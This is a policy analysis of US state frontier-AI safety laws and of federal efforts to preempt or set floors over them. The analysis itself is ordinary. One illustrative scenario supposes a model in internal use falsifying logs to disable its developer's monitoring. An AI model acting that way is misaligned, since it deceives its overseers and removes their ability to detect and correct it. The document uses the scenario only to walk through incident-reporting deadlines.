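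A direct measure of the burden would be the amount that a company already complying with California's law must spend to also comply with New York's. Neither CCIA analysis gives this figure. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) conclude in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that frontier developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that advocates of preemption predicted. They base this on the text of the two laws, not on companies' accounts, so it is evidence of how much the duties overlap but only indirect evidence of cost.

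### The three frontier laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and the state later amended it to match California's law more closely. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
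|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| **Developers with the main duties** | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| **Published safety framework** | Required | Required | Required |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
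| **Independent audit** | Optional | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |

The California and New York entries on coverage, frameworks and deadlines come from the statutes, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) and *S. 8828* (New York State Senate). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* gives the deadlines in the bill that Illinois lawmakers passed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state's audit requirement as the first of its kind.

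All three laws center on the safety framework. In California and New York, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework must also cover the developer's safeguards, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers choose their own methods but must follow them. Frontier developers with less revenue don't need a framework, but must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new model.

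Even the two most similar state laws differ slightly. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* still treats the required frameworks as identical. A cautious company can write one framework to New York's more detailed standard and use it in both states.

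### One incident under three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large developer confirms that a model in ordinary internal use has falsified logs to disable the company's monitoring. The episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but nobody has been hurt. It qualifies as a reportable incident in California and New York, which define the term in the same words, and should also qualify under Illinois's similar definitions.

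The reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and the report to California is due by March 16. California and New York require the same four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The company can therefore write one report and send it to all three states by Thursday. If it waited until March 10, it would still be on time in California but six days late in New York, where the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

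New York's 72-hour period can also start earlier, because it runs from the moment a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it has not confirmed one. If engineers had those facts at 9 a.m. on Friday, February 26, the report would be due at 9 a.m. on Monday, just as the company confirmed the incident. A company that follows the strictest law must therefore use New York's starting point as well as its 72-hour limit.

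If the model had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority with jurisdiction, such as the police. If the danger had extended to several states, the company might have had to alert an authority in each one.

Some duties require separate work no matter how quickly the company reports. It must file with a different agency in each state. In New York it must also submit a statement of its owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. From 2028 it must hire an auditor under Illinois law. It can reuse some of that work, because California and New York both require a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model.

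A federal standard could reduce the duplication without preempting state laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that all three laws let companies meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. For example, New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but the company must send the state a copy of each report.

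### How far the convergence answers the patchwork argument

The claim that states will contradict one another largely fails for frontier developers under the three laws. The cost argument is also weaker because a company can do much of the work once. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary industry framework written to match all three laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, calling it "reverse federalism". Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

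The outcome is closer to the predicted single strict standard than to the predicted fifty different ones. A developer can't easily limit an audit of its safety practices to Illinois, because it trains the same model for everyone. The voting objection therefore still applies to most Americans, although legislatures in three states, with about a fifth of the country's population, have now approved the core rules.

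New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated to bring the text closer to California's. New York thus gave up stricter rules for the sake of consistency. California and Illinois have also accepted a version of the patchwork argument within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides recent city and county rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state.

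The laws could still become more different. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that a Michigan bill would require outside evaluation, as Illinois does, while a Massachusetts bill would leave it optional. New York's regulator may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Agencies can also interpret the same wording differently. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists basic choices California faces in implementing SB 53, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

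The three laws are weak evidence about the rest of state AI regulation. They cover a handful of large companies, many of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and legislators had a recent text to copy. Laws on automated decisions reach many more companies and differ in what they try to prevent. Hayden describes a Connecticut law that lets people opt out of certain automated profiling and requires companies to assess its impact. Illinois bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race when they use software to help choose among applicants. An employer in both states cannot satisfy one law by complying with the other.

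Chatbot laws differ in scope as well. California requires certain chatbots to tell users at regular intervals that they are not human, while Maine requires disclosure only where a reasonable customer might be misled. New Hampshire makes chatbot owners liable if their chatbots encourage a child to self-harm or use drugs. A company could probably build one chatbot that meets all these rules. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states are increasingly passing targeted laws like these, after governors blocked or weakened broader ones.

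Following the strictest rule in every state works less well when that rule prohibits the product. Utah lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the chatbot is not human, label advertisements and protect users' data. Illinois requires a licensed professional to provide mental health services, including those offered through AI. A company selling such a chatbot must either withdraw it from both states and lose customers it could legally serve in Utah, or operate differently in each.

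## How Congress and the White House have tried to override state AI laws

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have become narrower since 2025. The first attempt would have suspended nearly all of these laws for ten years without replacing them with a federal rule. President Trump then turned to executive power, with few results so far. The leading bills of December 2026 would regulate frontier developers and leave stricter state laws in force.

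### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law, existing or new, "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

The main exception was for generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other systems that do a comparable job. A state could have used its ordinary fraud statute against a company that cheated customers through a chatbot, but it could not have enforced a law requiring only chatbots to identify themselves. States could also have kept criminal penalties and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

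Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to remove the moratorium and lost 24 to 29. Frank Pallone, their senior member, argued that the moratorium would leave states powerless against harmful algorithms. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts also wanted it removed. Scott Peters of California thought preemption might be appropriate for AI but objected to the moratorium's ten-year length. Trahan and Peters later sponsored a bill that combined preemption with federal rules.

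Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But any senator can challenge a provision in a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws was open to that challenge, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to BEAD, the federal broadband program. The bill would have added $500 million to BEAD, and a state that took any of the new money would have had to suspend its AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's leading Democrat, argued that the wording also put states' shares of the original $42.45 billion at risk.

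The House version would have bound every state, but the Senate version would have let a state keep enforcing its laws if it refused the money. This change did not satisfy opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress in May to drop the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. They objected to losing protections their states had already enacted.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to preserve her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the period to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But the exemption applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics expected companies to use that condition against the laws the exemption was supposed to save, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a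 day later.

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise collapsed. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defections could have defeated the provision.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump backed a national override in November, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The leaders published no agreed text, so it is uncertain which state laws the measure would have displaced or what would have replaced them. On December 2, after objections from both parties, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise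 acknowledged that the defense bill would not include preemption. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the AI provisions that passed concerned how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology.

### Executive Order 14365

Nine days later, on December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directs federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress enacts such a policy, so its effect depends on what the agencies do.

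The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026 and joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act in April. The department's main objection to the Act relied on neither argument, and Colorado replaced the Act before any court had ruled.

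The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected Colorado's original Act to be listed. Two other parts of the order depend on the list. States with listed laws would lose access to some BEAD money, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication.

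It is unclear whether Commerce has published the list or the FCC has started. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's federal moves, mentions neither. It describes the main attempts of the past year as the order itself, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement.

The threat to broadband money has also developed slowly. About $21 billion remained in BEAD after the administration cut the program's construction costs. As far as federal law allows, the order makes states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", which are for purposes other than building networks. The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was supposed to issue the conditions by March 11, but five days before the deadline it postponed them to review comments,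 according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In a June congressional letter, the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026) complained that states still lacked basic guidance.

When NTIA did issue a notice in September, it directed some of the $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked adequate service. The agency put off guidance on other uses until it knew how much serving them would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that choosing locations, taking bids and approving plans could take up to 277 days, or until June 2027. One outside estimate puts the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion for the federal government to use as leverage over state AI laws.

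The order also requires agencies to determine whether they may reserve other discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding promise not to enforce one while they receive the money. A state that signed would keep its law and could enforce it again after the grant ended.

The FTC missed the order's March 11 deadline for a policy statement on deceptive AI outputs. On July 1, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed version. The proposal describes a law like Colorado's AI Act, which the state had by then replaced, as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

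The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, raised much the same objection as EFF and urged the FTC to abandon the statement. "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law," it wrote on July 31. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Broadband Breakfast was still watching for a court ruling on the FTC's theory or one resulting from the task force's work.

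### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

The order also required two White House advisers to draft a legislative recommendation to Congress. It barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The White House released the resulting legislative framework on March 20, 2026.

The framework mainly distinguishes between developing AI and using it. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states could not regulate development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They could regulate uses of AI as long as they did not unduly burden lawful ones, but they could not penalize developers for other people's illegal use of their models. States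 could still enforce general child-protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

The interstate argument supports having Congress decide, but it does not establish how strict the rules should be. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". CCIA head Matt Schruers welcomed its urgency but warned that overly restrictive rules "may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reports. The framework only made recommendations, which Congress has not enacted.

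On June 4, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a more detailed bargain in a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years and imposed federal duties on developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists a voluntary federal program for testing models and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

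The override extended well beyond safety laws. It covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which Trahan's office said included a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). California could therefore have lost a disclosure rule that the draft did not replace.

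The sponsors argued that a lasting policy had to be "written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jung also thought that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. But members of both parties opposed the draft. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The White House wanted preemption but had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

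Safety advocates liked the draft's federal rules but objected to how much state law it would override. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law. Both objections left room for a deal that preempted less.

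Obernolte and Trahan offered one on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Peters was one of them. The bill applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties grow with a company's size:

- Every frontier developer would have to report serious safety incidents and publish information about each new model's capabilities and risks.
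- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organization, which would continuously assess whether its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk.

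The secretary of commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and control over state purchasing. California's law on training data would probably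 survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk.

Courts might have to decide what "new" means. States had enacted two of the three targeted laws before the sponsors introduced the bill, and Illinois enacted the third that same month. All three would survive if "new" covers only obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, but their main provisions would be preempted if it covers any obligation beyond the federal duties.

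The override could also free some developers from having to publish a safety framework, because the federal and state thresholds differ. All three state laws require a framework from a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years. That developer would fall below the bill's spending threshold for the same duty, and states could no longer require a framework if the override reached their existing laws. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be free of the states' main duties but subject to the federal ones.

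The narrower clause won over some critics. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, backed the new bill because it left state authority over privacy, child safety and consumer protection intact. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that accountable verifiers can keep up with AI, unlike fixed rules. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

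### The turn to floor preemption

Other groups wanted Congress to leave stronger state laws in place. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others told the Senate in a letter that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory safety standards and independent audits, with states free to add further requirements.

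Trahan moved to that position on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Her revised summary of the FRONTIER Act replaced the override with floor preemption. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

Two stronger proposals also leave in place state laws that are more protective. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

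| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who evaluates models** | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Main control on models** | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
| **Republican backer** | None formally | None | Maloy |

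The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest weakness. State laws would be the main binding safeguards until then, and a federal ceiling on those laws that took effect immediately would have removed them before the federal rules began.

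Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support gives floor preemption a Republican defense based on states' rights, an argument the governors had also used against the moratorium.

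### Who decides that a state law is more protective

The sponsors have not made clear in their public summaries who would compare state and federal rules under a federal floor. If the final text does not assign this task, judges will decide case by case when a company or the federal government argues that a state law is too weak to avoid preemption. Congress could instead give the decision to the new Commerce Department regulator, much as the federal law on electronic money transfers lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state rule gives consumers greater protection. An agency could decide sooner than the courts, but an administration hostile to state regulation could use that power to find that few state laws qualify.

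A 72-hour reporting deadline is more protective than a 15-day one if everything else is equal. But suppose a state's 72-hour deadline applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, while a federal 15-day deadline covers every frontier developer. If a court compares the two laws as a whole, it isn't obvious which protects people more. If it compares them provision by provision, the state's deadline survives for the large companies and the federal deadline covers the rest. Congress could avoid much of the litigation over which law is more protective by specifying a provision-by-provision comparison.

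Other comparisons involve a trade-off. A state might require developers to publish more details of their security tests than federal law does. That would help outsiders check a company's claims, but it could also help attackers. The statute would need to specify which kind of protection counts.

A federal floor would do little for companies that want a single rulebook. A developer would still have to meet New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit requirement, and would have a federal regulator as well. Any state could add a stricter duty the following year. Even on its own assumptions, CCIA's $600 billion estimate for preemption applies to a single national rule, which a floor would not provide. Broadband Breakfast also asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the present patchwork of state laws.

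Companies could still avoid some duplicate work because the three state frontier AI laws have clauses that recognize equivalent federal standards. How much they avoided would depend on how willing the states were to accept federal reports and audits as equivalent.

None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress does not enact by early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Democrats will control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.
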